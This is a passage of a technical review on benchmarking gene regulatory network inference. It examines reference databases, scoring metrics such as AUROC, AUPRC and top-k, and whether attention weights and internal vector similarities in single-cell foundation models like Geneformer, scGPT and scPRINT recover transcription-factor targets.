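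Each dataset comes with three kinds of reference:

- ChIP-seq data from the same or a similar cell type
- general TF-target links from DoRothEA, TRRUST and a database called RegNetwork
- STRING, whose links may not be transcriptional at all, as *PSGRN* points out

The mouse embryonic stem cells also have a fourth reference, based on experiments that removed or boosted a TF. *CoDiffGRN* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the numbers of regulators, genes and links in each reference. The percentages below, for TFs plus 500 genes, are the shares of possible regulator-gene pairs that count as true.

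| Dataset | Cells | ChIP-seq, matched cell type | General TF-target links | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells | 758 | 16% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Human liver cells | 425 | 38% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Mouse dendritic cells | 383 | 9% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Mouse embryonic stem cells | 421 | 34% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Mouse blood stem cells, red-cell line | 1,071 | 58% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Mouse blood stem cells, granulocyte-macrophage line | 889 | 54% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
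| Mouse blood stem cells, lymphoid line | 847 | 52% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

In all three blood datasets, more than half of the possible pairs count as true under ChIP-seq. TFs are unlikely to regulate that many genes each, so much of this is probably binding without effect. A method that guesses will be right more than half the time against this reference, but less than 5% of the time against the general links for the same cells. A precision reported "on BEELINE" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the reference.

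Two papers may not be comparable even when their datasets have the same name. For mouse embryonic stem cells with TFs plus 500 genes, *KEGNI* lists 1,120 genes. *FlowGRN* (Tong and Pang, 2026) has 501 genes and only 139 true links, because Tong and Pang selected genes differently and replaced the reference networks. They switched to DoRothEA and CollecTRI because BEELINE's networks had not changed since 2020. BEELINE's networks use version 11 of STRING and the 2017 version of TRRUST, according to *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation*. *RegNetwork 2025* (2026) describes a more recent major update to another of BEELINE's sources.

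Newer references don't make the task easier. On the human embryonic stem cells, Tong and Pang's method had the best average precision of the nine they compared, at 0.0125, but guessing would get 0.0122. On the red-cell data, their method scored about twice as well as guessing.

### What the scores measure

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare true pairs are, which makes it useful for comparing datasets but can badly mislead a biologist choosing which predictions to test.

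Suppose a TF has 1,000 candidate targets, of which 10 are true, and an edge score has an AUROC of 0.70. On average, 30% of the 990 false candidates, or 297 genes, rank above a true target.

For a more exact picture, assume that the scores of true and false pairs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the means are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

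where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to *d* = 0.74. Now set a cut-off that only 1% of the false pairs pass. It lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean and 2.33 − 0.74 = 1.59 above the mean of the true pairs, so about 5.6% of the true pairs pass. The expected numbers are:

- false pairs: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9
- true pairs: 10 × 0.056 ≈ 0.56

Precision, the share of selected pairs that are true, is 0.56 / 10.46, or about 5%. That is five times better than picking genes at random, but a laboratory would still have to test about 19 predictions to find one true target.

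Many studies test a model on equal numbers of true and false pairs instead. The same edge score and the same cut-off then look far better:

| | 10 true, 990 false | 500 true, 500 false |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| True pairs above the cut-off | 0.56 | 28 |
| False pairs above the cut-off | 9.9 | 5 |
| Precision at the cut-off | 5% | 85% |
| AUPRC | about 0.03 | about 0.69 |
| AUPRC from guessing | 0.01 | 0.50 |

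Only the mix of test pairs has changed. The AUPRC in the table averages precision over all levels of recall, the share of true pairs found. It reflects how rare true pairs are only if they are just as rare in the test set. Müller-Dott and colleagues, for example, report a median AUPRC of 0.77 for CollecTRI on classes balanced by random sampling. Balancing was reasonable because they wanted to compare collections that cover different numbers of TFs. But random ranking would score about 0.50 on balanced classes, and an AUPRC of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of CollecTRI's links are correct.

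The 5% figure depends on the assumption about normal distributions. Another edge score could place four of the ten true targets at the top and scatter the other six at random. Its AUROC would also be 0.70, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, but its top ten would contain four true targets. This second score would be far more useful in the laboratory, but AUROC does not distinguish the two.

Top-k scores address this by using only the *k* highest-ranked pairs. Precision at *k* is the share of these pairs that are true. Song and colleagues use two related measures for each TF's ranked list of genes. Hits@K is the share of known targets that rank in the top K, and mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank across the known targets. If three known targets rank 1st, 4th and 100th, Hits@10 is 2/3 and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.42. Song and colleagues argue that such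 measures suit biologists, who can test only a few predictions.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* compared scGPT's attention weights in kidney cells with TRRUST, using three model sizes and three random seeds. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, the top-k score fell in all nine runs. The AUROC did not fall in any of them, and it rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells increased to 3,000. If only one measure were reported, more data could appear either helpful or harmful, depending on the measure.

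Top-k scores are unstable when true links are very rare. The early precision ratio divides the precision among the top *k* pairs by the precision expected from random guessing, with *k* equal to the number of links in the reference. On the mouse embryonic stem cells, Tong and Pang report a ratio of 39 for an older method, LEAP. With 139 true links among about 250,000 ordered pairs, that ratio corresponds to three correct links in the top 139. One more or one fewer would have changed it by about 13.

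### Unlisted links and the wrong cell type

All these measures need false pairs, but almost no database records that a TF does not regulate a gene, so researchers usually treat every unlisted pair as false. Suppose the TF in the example really has 20 targets and the reference lists only ten. If the edge score ranks listed and unlisted targets equally well, the missing targets lower the measured AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.698. But the true precision at the cut-off is about 10%, while the measured precision is about 5%. Even a perfect edge score, which ranks all 20 targets first, would have a measured precision of only 50% among those 20.

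Links are not missing from curated databases at random. Curators record links that someone chose to study, so the unlisted targets are more likely to be obscure genes. An edge score that ranks obscure genes low for no good reason can therefore have an inflated AUROC. This can make comparisons between methods unfair, whereas random omissions would only make the absolute numbers too low.

Another mismatch arises because TRRUST and CollecTRI each give one list for all cell types. If a model correctly gives the edge between GATA1 and HBB a low score in T cells, that counts as a miss. The *scPRINT* benchmark compared separate networks for 26 cell types with Omnipath, a single collection of about 90,000 curated links that ignores cell type. This kind of test cannot reward a model for getting the differences between cell types right, so a model that gave the same average network for every cell type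 might do just as well.

Checking a network against several imperfect references does not settle whether its links are real, because the references barely overlap. Müller-Dott and colleagues compared the targets that CollecTRI and other collections list for the same TFs. On average, the shared targets made up 1% of all the targets in either collection. In the data behind DoRothEA, 96.3% of TF-target pairs had only one of the four kinds of evidence, and 56 pairs had all four. Han and colleagues interpret the small overlap between curated databases as a sign that each is incomplete rather than wrong. That is plausible for lists that curators checked by hand, but less so for links that come only from binding or expression data.

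When the collections agree, they are often not independent. CollecTRI contains both TRRUST and the most confident part of DoRothEA, so good results against all three are closer to one success than three. Good results against both binding data and knockdowns from the same cell type would be stronger evidence for an edge score, because those experiments have different errors.

### Larger screens and causal benchmarks

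Knockdown screens solve some of these problems because they measure both the genes that respond and those that don't, so researchers do not have to treat unstudied pairs as negative. But coverage is very uneven across cell types. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* could evaluate 1,251 perturbations in RPE1 but only seven each in primary T cells and in neurons grown from stem cells. Geneformer's training data also lacks the kinds of cells to which the two well-covered lines, K562 and RPE1, belong.

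BEELINE's real datasets contain no interventions, so they can't be used to test how well a method uses interventional data. CausalBench, a newer benchmark built on the Replogle screens, relies less on reference lists. One of its measures is how far a predicted target's expression shifts when the proposed regulator is knocked down. This is a better test of causal claims, but a method still gets credit for predicting indirect effects. Hegde and colleagues also mention geneRNIB, a benchmark that its developers can extend as new datasets appear.

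Larger screens would help most if they covered the same TFs in many normal cell types, ideally with binding data from the same cells. Researchers could then test whether a model's edge scores change between cell types as the measured responses do. Measurements soon after a knockdown would also help separate direct targets from indirect ones, which usually take longer to respond.

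## Attention weights read as gene networks

Researchers who want a gene network from a single-cell foundation model usually start with its attention weights, which already form tables with a row and a column for every gene. A model produces hundreds of these tables for every cell, and the resulting network depends on how researchers average or otherwise combine them.

### From attention tables to edge scores

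Suppose one attention head has these invented weights in a red-cell precursor:

| Gene being updated | Weight on HBB | Weight on KLF1 | Weight on GATA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBB | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| KLF1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GATA1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each row of attention weights sums to 1. The head gives GATA1 a weight of 0.6 when it updates KLF1's vector, but gives KLF1 a weight of only 0.3 when it updates GATA1's. Reading this as a link from GATA1 to KLF1 would be correct.

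Geneformer V2-316M has 324 heads, so a cell with a full list of 4,096 genes yields about 5.4 billion attention weights. There is no standard way to reduce them to one edge score per gene pair. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* averages Geneformer's weights over the 18 heads in a layer and then over cells, which leaves one score per pair for each of the 18 layers. The benchmark in *scPRINT* averages over all of Geneformer's heads, but for scGPT it uses only the last layer. In their own analysis, scGPT's developers also compared attention in perturbed cells with attention in control cells. The *scPRINT* benchmark leaves out this comparison because most of its datasets contain no perturbations.

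There were good reasons to expect attention weights to reflect gene regulation. Attention is the only step in which the model combines information from different genes. Predicting a hidden gene requires information from other genes, and its regulators should be among the most informative. There was also a precedent in ESM2, a protein language model whose developers had used known structures to identify informative attention heads.

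But targets also carry information about their regulators, so a large weight need not point from cause to effect. In the *scPRINT* benchmark, the developers treat the gene being updated as the target and the gene receiving the weight as the regulator, but they swapped these roles for Omnipath, one of their reference networks, because all the methods did much better that way. They explain that most regulators in Omnipath have few listed targets, which fits the swapped table better. Someone without a reference network would not know which way to read the table.

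### scPRINT's benchmark

scPRINT provides the strongest evidence in favour of attention-derived networks. Its developers designed the model with gene networks in mind. It represents each gene by a vector that ESM2 computes from the gene's protein sequence, and adds the gene's expression and its position in the genome, because neighbouring genes often share regulatory DNA. In training, the developers removed about 60% of each cell's RNA counts and had the model restore them. The model also had to compress each cell into a few vectors and predict labels such as cell type and disease.

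scPRINT averages the queries and keys of cells of the same type, then computes one attention table per head. Users can average all the heads or only some of them. The developers selected heads by fitting a linear classifier to predict known links from the heads' weights, then averaged the heads with positive coefficients.

The developers compared scPRINT with scGPT, Geneformer V2, GENIE3 (the decision-tree method described earlier) and DeepSEM, a smaller neural network that learns a gene network from a single dataset. The main test used 26 cell types from kidney, retina and colon. Every method received the same 1,024 cells per type and the same 5,000 genes. scPRINT, with all its heads averaged, recovered 67% more Omnipath links than GENIE3, and scGPT recovered 42% more. The AUPRC was very low for every method, which the developers attributed to Omnipath being incomplete and not distinguishing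 between cell types.

Another test used ENCODE, a large collection of binding data. For 20% of the TFs with ENCODE data, scPRINT's strongest links were significantly enriched for the TF's targets. scGPT's networks had no such enrichment in any of the 26 cell types.

The most relevant test used embryonic stem cells from humans and mice. Its reference contains only links supported by both binding data and perturbation experiments, the best available evidence for direct regulation. scPRINT did better than all the other methods, while scGPT and Geneformer sometimes did worse than guessing. But the reference covers only a few dozen TFs, and the developers warn that the results vary a lot. They also point out that a method can do well on it just by identifying the highly connected TFs, a form of degree bias.

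On a much larger reference from the K562 knockdown screen, GENIE3 came first and scPRINT second, although GENIE3 had no pretraining and used only the 1,024 cells. scPRINT overtook GENIE3 when the developers selected its heads using half of the screen's links, an advantage GENIE3 did not have. When they counted only links from TFs, the scores of most methods fell sharply, but GENIE3's did not. Selecting heads with Omnipath did not help in K562, and the best heads differed between references. The developers therefore recommend averaging all the heads unless the user has some high-confidence links for selecting them.

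It is also unclear how much of scPRINT's success comes from expression data. Omnipath includes many interactions between proteins, and the ESM2 protein vectors may already contain some information about which proteins interact. The developers also simulated 1,000 cells from a published network of 3,546 links, and only scPRINT recovered a meaningful part of it. They suggest that the model had already learned those links in pretraining. If so, it recalled them rather than inferring them from the simulated cells. Recalled links could be useful to biologists, but they would not show which links are active in a particular cell type.

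The benchmark shows that scPRINT's networks are often better than other networks. It did not include a gene-level baseline, such as a list of genes that tend to have many links or to respond to any perturbation, so it does not show whether scPRINT's networks would beat one.

### Curated links in Geneformer and scGPT

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did include such baselines. The preprint appeared in February 2026, and *BMC Genomics* published a revised version in July, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, with a narrower claim in its full title. The study has 37 analyses, mostly of Geneformer V2-316M and scGPT, with curated-link recovery and perturbation-target prediction as separate tasks, and the results differ sharply between the two.

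Kendiukhov scored the attention in each layer of Geneformer against curated links, using 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells. The table gives the AUROC for some of the layers, which are numbered from 0 to 17.

| Layer | TRRUST (regulation) | STRING (protein associations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.631 | 0.530 |
| 13 | 0.708 | 0.574 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
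| 17 | 0.664 | 0.485 |
| Plain correlation | 0.649 | 0.562 |

TRRUST links score highest at layer 15, and STRING associations at layer 0, the first layer. Kendiukhov describes this as a hierarchy, with protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. The trends are statistically significant but not very smooth. Layer 1 scores 0.691 for TRRUST, higher than the last layer, and much of the STRING trend comes from layer 0.

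At its best, attention is clearly better than correlation at ranking TRRUST links. But the test contains only 175 of these links among about four million ordered pairs, and none was among the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention in any layer that Kendiukhov checked. A random selection of 1,000 pairs would probably contain none either, so this does not contradict the AUROC. Still, a laboratory that tested the top of the list would have had no known links there to support the ranking.

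Degree bias explains a good part of the score. In a separate analysis at layer 13, attention had an AUROC of 0.66 for TRRUST. When Kendiukhov shuffled the reference links but kept the number of links per gene, the AUROC was still about 0.63. Most of the advantage over chance therefore comes from how many recorded links each gene has. The remaining 0.03 reflects which genes are linked to each other, and it is only just statistically significant.

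The results also vary a lot between tissues. scGPT's attention reached an AUROC of 0.93 in kidney cells but only 0.46 to 0.51 in brain cells. The kidney result is based on just 51 TRRUST links among 3.7 million pairs. In brain tissue, correlation and GENIE3 also scored only about 0.52, so TRRUST may be a poor reference for the brain.

The published version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, adds a test on the nine individual TFs that had at least four usable TRRUST targets with a known direction of effect. For all nine, attention at layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes more often than not, with a mean AUROC of 0.654. This is the study's best evidence that Geneformer's attention contains information about direct targets, but the effect is modest and was weaker in RPE1, where the mean AUROC over 54 TFs was 0.559.

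### Splitting cells by state

Averaging over a mixed sample can hide a link that exists in only one kind of cell. If a gene pair scores 0.5 in 100 cells and 0 in the other 900, its average is 0.05, and it may rank below many pairs with weak scores in all cells. To avoid this, Kendiukhov's Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI) groups cells by the similarity of the model's vectors for them, computes edge scores within each group, and keeps each pair's highest score.

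Both versions of the paper report that CSSI improves the recovery of TRRUST links in brain data by a factor of up to 1.85, with the best results at five to seven groups. In the preprint's supplement, however, the 1.85 figure comes from a simulated dataset of 600 cells in six states, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.486 to 0.900. In real blood cells, recovery improved by a factor of 1.16, which was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

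It is also doubtful how far these results apply to attention, because the methods sections describe the edge scores within each group as Spearman correlations, which compare the genes' ranks across cells. The supplement does report a test of CSSI on Geneformer's actual attention tables, from 497 brain cells. CSSI raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.590 at layer 8 but made no difference at layer 13, which was already the best layer at 0.694. In another experiment with correlation scores, mixing in more cell types improved recovery, contrary to the argument about averaging.

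Computing networks separately for each cell type makes sense because the links differ between cell types, but there is little evidence that it recovers much hidden information from attention.

### Which genes respond to a knockdown

To predict perturbation targets, Kendiukhov used each knocked-down gene's edge scores to rank the genes that might respond. The K562 test covers 280 knockdowns and uses attention from layer 13, while the RPE1 test covers more than 1,100 and uses layer 15. Kendiukhov had picked layer 13 in advance because it did best on the brain data.

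| AUROC for predicting which genes respond | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Mean expression of the responding gene | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Share of cells in which it has a zero count | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| The three gene-level features combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
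| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

In K562, attention from a model with 316 million parameters did no better than gene correlations computed from 2,000 cells. Ranking genes by their variance did much better than both, even though that ranking is the same for every knockdown.

A weaker score can still improve a stronger one if it contains different information. To test this, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression on the three gene-level features, with and without attention, and evaluated it on held-out knockdowns. Over all 559,720 pairs in K562, adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.000). Attention also added little when the responding genes were held out as well, or when boosted decision trees replaced the regression. The largest gain in any of these variants was 0.009 in AUPRC.

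In RPE1 cells, attention did much better than correlation but still added nothing to the gene-level features. When Kendiukhov compared each responding gene only with non-responding genes of similar mean, variance and share of zeros, attention fell to 0.568 and correlation to 0.561, which removed nearly all of the difference between them. In a third dataset, where experimenters had switched genes on in K562 cells, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

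A score for gene pairs can act as a score for single genes. If a highly variable gene has large attention weights with almost every other gene, it will rank near the top of the list for every knockdown. Because variable genes often count as responding, the attention score will look successful even though nothing in it is specific to the gene that was switched off. This probably explains most of the RPE1 result.

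Attention weights leave out part of the calculation, since a head can give a gene a large weight and still pass on little if that gene's value vector is small. Kendiukhov therefore also compared genes by the vectors that the heads produce. This worked worse, with an AUROC of 0.587 at the best layer. Two genes have similar vectors when they receive similar information from the rest of the cell, even if they exchange none with each other.

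How much do these results count against the idea that attention contains regulatory links? Less than the huge number of pairs suggests. Suppose three of the 56 or so genes that respond to a typical K562 knockdown are direct targets. With gene-level features alone, a responding gene outranks 89.5% of the non-responding ones on average. If attention moved the three direct targets to the very top, the AUROC would rise by

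(3 / 56) × (1 − 0.895) ≈ 0.006

That is well outside the confidence interval, so attention identifies direct targets far less well than this. But if attention moved those targets only a tenth of the way, the gain would be about 0.0006, too close to the margin of error to detect reliably.

A more serious limitation is that only 14 of the 280 genes knocked down in K562 are TFs. The other 266 have no direct targets of the kind a gene regulatory network lists. Kendiukhov reports the same pattern for both groups, but the TF group is small. So although the experiment is a very good test of whether attention helps predict knockdown effects in general, it is a fairly weak test of whether attention identifies TF targets.

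### Two controls that seem to disagree

Kendiukhov twice checked whether other properties of the data could explain attention's success with TRRUST. The results look contradictory, since 97% of the TRRUST signal remained in one check but about 76% disappeared in the other.

Controlling for the correlation between the two genes' expression levels left 97% of the association between attention and being a TRRUST pair, which fell from 0.363 to 0.353. Attention is therefore not just a copy of co-expression. The two do overlap somewhat, since attention scores and co-expression had correlations of 0.31 to 0.42 elsewhere in the study.

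The 76% figure comes from controlling for properties of single genes, such as mean expression and variance. Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from these properties, subtracted the prediction, and tested the remainder. The AUROC for TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. The same control lowered the AUROC of correlation scores only from 0.63 to 0.62. In RPE1, attention lost about 88% of its advantage.

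Both results can be true. A score that is high whenever both genes are strongly expressed will do well on a database that mostly lists strongly expressed genes, even if the genes in each pair are uncorrelated. Controlling for correlation would then change nothing, but controlling for expression level would remove the whole effect. Geneformer's attention appears to be a milder case.

The second control matters more for gene networks because a network describes relationships between pairs of genes. This control may be slightly too strict, since TFs and their well-known targets could have typical expression levels for biological reasons, and subtracting those levels would then remove some real information. But the same information is available from the expression table, without any model.

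### Removing attention heads

If some heads track regulation and the model relies on them, removing them should reduce its performance. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 of Geneformer's heads by how well each recovered TRRUST links, then repeated the K562 knockdown test with the best ones removed and, for comparison, with random heads removed. The table shows how far the AUROC fell from 0.704.

| Heads removed | Best at recovering TRRUST | Random |
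|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, and that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network. The evidence for this is weak. Removing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC by a statistically significant but tiny 0.007, and removing 50 barely changed it. If random heads mattered more, removing 50 should do more damage than removing 20, so the drop at 20 probably reflects which heads were drawn.

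The design also has a likely flaw. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for attention at layer 13. A transformer calculates its layers in order, so a change in layer 14 or later cannot affect layer 13. This would explain why the AUROC stayed at exactly its starting value after removing all 18 heads in layer 14, and after switching off the feed-forward block (the other main part of a layer) in layer 15. The heads that are best at recovering TRRUST probably sit mostly in late layers, where the TRRUST scores are highest, so removing them could hardly change the result, whatever their function. Random heads come from all layers, including early ones that do affect layer 13.

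A better test would measure the effect on the model's own predictions, and the study has some data on this. To check that the interventions had an effect, Kendiukhov replaced the attention of selected heads with equal weights for all genes and measured how far the model's output moved. The change was 23 times larger for the heads that are good at recovering TRRUST than for the same number of random heads. By this measure, Geneformer relies on them more than on random heads. The whole difference could be because late heads are closer to the output, but the result doesn't support the view that these heads are unimportant.

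The preprint contained ablations of Geneformer only. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* adds ablations of scGPT and measures their effect on the recovery of TRRUST links. The simpler experiment left the model unchanged and excluded heads from the attention average. Excluding the 50 best of scGPT's 96 heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.003, from about 0.707. The other heads evidently contain nearly the same information, as one would expect if much of it concerns single genes.

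The other experiment switched off attention heads while scGPT was running, so that later layers did not receive their output. It used 100 cells from each of three tissues.

| Tissue | AUROC with all heads | Drop without the 20 best heads | Drop without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.781 | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

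These effects are much larger than in Geneformer, partly because 20 heads are a fifth of the total. The best heads did not matter consistently more than random ones, but the random draws varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The result makes it unlikely that a handful of heads in scGPT hold most of the regulatory information, but it does not show that the heads are interchangeable.

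### A planted network

A result of "no incremental value" is convincing only if the method could have detected such value. The preprint lists the lack of a decisive check for this among its limitations. For the published version, Kendiukhov simulated an experiment with a known network of 300 genes, in which 20 TFs had six to eight direct targets each. The simulation included 5,000 control cells, a perturbation of every TF, random noise and some missing counts.

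Adding edge scores to gene-level features then raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, depending on how strong the direct and indirect effects were. When Kendiukhov shuffled the labels that marked the true targets, adding the scores changed the AUROC by between −0.04 and +0.06. The method can therefore detect information about gene pairs, even when indirect effects are strong.

But the simulation was far easier than the real problem. Kendiukhov rescaled the simulated genes to have equal variance, which made variance useless as a feature and left the edge scores much more to add. In K562 the gene-level features already reach 0.895, so no edge score could add more than 0.105. Every simulated perturbation also hit a TF, compared with one in 20 of the real ones. The control shows that the method isn't broken, but not how weak a signal it could detect in real cells. It also didn't use a foundation model,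 so it can't show whether attention would pick up a planted network.

### The published paper's narrower claim

The preprint's full title states that attention "captures co-expression rather than unique regulatory signal", and its discussion says that pairwise edge scores carry no regulatory information beyond gene-level features. The published paper's title claims only that attention-derived scores add nothing to gene-level features for predicting the targets of perturbations, and its conclusion allows that attention contains some information about direct regulation.

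The narrower version fits the evidence better. Attention kept 97% of its TRRUST signal after the control for co-expression, so co-expression poorly describes what attention captures. The preprint's own supplement acknowledges this and names gene-level features as the main confound. Failing to predict knockdown responses also cannot show that regulatory links are absent, because buffering can hide the effect of a real link. The new results for nine TFs are also hard to reconcile with a complete absence of regulatory signal.

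The published paper recommends attention scores, with cells split by state, as a source of hypotheses for laboratory tests. That seems a little generous, because the evidence for splitting is weak and much of the TRRUST signal comes from properties of single genes. Anyone who uses the scores this way should at least check that they rank known targets better than expression level and variance do. Both versions stress that the results apply to particular components, not the whole model, and suggest looking for regulation in the residual stream instead.

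## Distances between genes inside the model

If Geneformer or scGPT has learned that GATA1 regulates KLF1, its vectors for the two genes might be unusually similar. Kendiukhov tested this in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (*BMC Bioinformatics*, July 2026). The study uses kidney, immune and lung cells, plus a second, independent set of lung cells.

### Similarity after removing the average

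Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), whatever their lengths. It works poorly when all the vectors share a large common part. Take three genes with invented vectors of two numbers each:

GATA1 = (10, 1), KLF1 = (10, 2), CD3E = (10, −3)

The cosine similarity is 0.995 between GATA1 and KLF1 and 0.92 between GATA1 and CD3E. Both are high because of the shared 10, which contains no information about which genes belong together. Centred cosine subtracts the mean vector **m** of all the genes first:

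centred cosine(*s*, *t*) = (**h**ₛ − **m**) · (**h**ₜ − **m**) / (|**h**ₛ − **m**| × |**h**ₜ − **m**|)

Here **h**ₛ is the TF's vector and **h**ₜ is the possible target's. In the example, the mean is (10, 0), and centring changes the two similarities to 1 and −1. The correction helped in lung cells, where plain cosine improved the AUROC for predicting regulatory links by only 0.001 and centred cosine improved it by about 0.010.

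To measure such improvements, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression to separate TRRUST links from unlisted pairs, with three unlisted pairs for every link. The regression's first inputs were the mean expression, variance and detection rate of each gene in the pair, six features in total. Kendiukhov then added the similarities and recorded how much the AUROC rose. The best version used one centred cosine per layer, which meant 12 for scGPT and 18 for Geneformer.

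| Tissue | TRRUST links | Expression features only | With scGPT similarities | Gain, scGPT | Gain, Geneformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 288 | 0.505 | 0.627 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Immune | 735 | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| Lung | 8,195 | 0.575 | 0.603 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Second lung set | 7,504 | 0.581 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.050 |

The kidney result is the most impressive but is based on the fewest links. The lung results are probably more reliable. But they use 8,195 links, nearly the whole human TRRUST list, so they mostly test general knowledge about regulation rather than anything specific to lung.

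The gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. In kidney, Kendiukhov shuffled the plain cosine values among the gene pairs 60 times and never got a gain as large as the real one. Shuffling the labels 40 times produced a gain that large once. But both kinds of shuffling destroy information about single genes as well as about pairs, so they cannot show which kind the similarities contain.

A more informative control replaced the random unlisted pairs with pairs whose genes have similar numbers of TRRUST links. Degree bias was a concern because in Kendiukhov's attention preprint it accounted for 0.19 of the 0.26 by which one edge score exceeded chance. With the matched pairs, the gain barely changed in kidney (0.147 against 0.150) and rose in lung. This counts against a simple degree explanation, but Kendiukhov matched the genes in only five broad bins, and the most heavily studied genes can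 differ a lot within a bin.

Kendiukhov also chose one fixed procedure and reran it on the two lung sets as a confirmation, which gave gains of about 0.03. Kendiukhov describes these sets as held out, but also reports introducing centring after plain cosine had failed in lung, and combining layers to improve the result in the second lung set. The rerun shows that the gain is stable across samples of cells, but it isn't an independent test of the method.

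### What the similarities add in practice

Similarities inside the model also improved on conventional network inference. Kendiukhov gave the classifier the expression features, gene correlations and a GENIE3-style score, then added the similarities. The AUROC rose by 0.085 in kidney and by 0.023 to 0.028 elsewhere. The conventional methods were fairly easy to improve on, because the correlations and GENIE3-style scores had raised the AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.035 over the expression features alone.

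Among the 50 highest-ranked pairs in each tissue, links were 1.6 to 2.1 times as common as in the test set. A quarter of the test pairs are links, so roughly 20 to 26 of the 50 were correct. A laboratory choosing from all possible pairs would do much worse, because true links are far rarer among them.

The gain also varied between cell types. With a single scGPT layer, the gain was 0.066 in CD8 T cells (which kill infected cells), 0.042 in CD4 T cells (which mostly help other immune cells) and 0.034 in B cells. In the lung, it was 0.009 in macrophages and indistinguishable from zero in two cell types that line the air sacs. Kendiukhov suggests that CD8 T cells show the largest gain because activation changes their gene expression so much, but does not rule out other causes, such as better TRRUST coverage of the genes these cells express.

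Much of the signal may not depend on the cell. Similarities between Geneformer's input-layer vectors, which are the same in every cell, gave gains of 0.048 in immune cells, 0.039 in lung and 0.046 in the second lung set. Using all 18 layers, which take the rest of the cell into account, gave 0.057, 0.037 and 0.050. Fixed vectors cannot represent links that are active in one cell type and inactive in another, so most of Geneformer's gain probably reflects general facts about genes.

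### Pairs of unfamiliar genes

In an ordinary test, most of the genes also appear in pairs the classifier was trained on. Suppose a well-studied target appears in 20 links and only five unlisted pairs. A classifier that labels every pair with this target as a link will be right 80% of the time without any information about the TF. The classifier receives no gene names, but a gene's expression level and its typical similarity to other genes partly identify the gene.

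Kendiukhov therefore repeated the test on pairs whose TF was absent from the training pairs, then on pairs whose target was absent, and finally on pairs with both absent. For the last version, Kendiukhov divided the TFs and the targets into four blocks each, tested the classifier on pairs within one block, and trained it only on pairs with both genes outside that block.

| Genes also in the training pairs | Kidney | Immune | Lung | Second lung set |
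|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFs and targets | 0.122 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Targets only | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| TFs only | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Neither | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |

The gain remains when at least one of the two genes appeared in the classifier's training data, and almost disappears when neither did. This pattern fits a classifier that has learned which genes tend to have links, or what roles they play. If regulators generally lay close to their targets, a classifier could learn that rule from some genes and apply it to pairs of genes it had not seen.

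The kidney result would be weak evidence by itself, because each test block contains only about 18 links if they are spread evenly over the blocks. But the lung test covers about 2,000 links and trains on about 4,600 at a time, which should be plenty for a classifier with so few features. The small gains that remain in the two lung sets are statistically distinguishable from zero, so there may be a trace of a general rule.

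The expression features also fell to an AUROC of about 0.50 in this test, and Kendiukhov concludes that the task becomes nearly impossible for any of the feature sets. That seems right for these features, but other data, such as maps of where TFs bind DNA, ought to help with unfamiliar genes.

Researchers who predict protein interactions have run into the same problem. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) examined methods with typical reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. When they scrambled the training interactions but kept each protein's number of partners, accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy fell to chance when they tested the methods on proteins unlike any in the training set. They also found that drawing the negative pairs uniformly, as Kendiukhov did in the main test, makes it easier for a method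 to succeed by recognising well-connected proteins.

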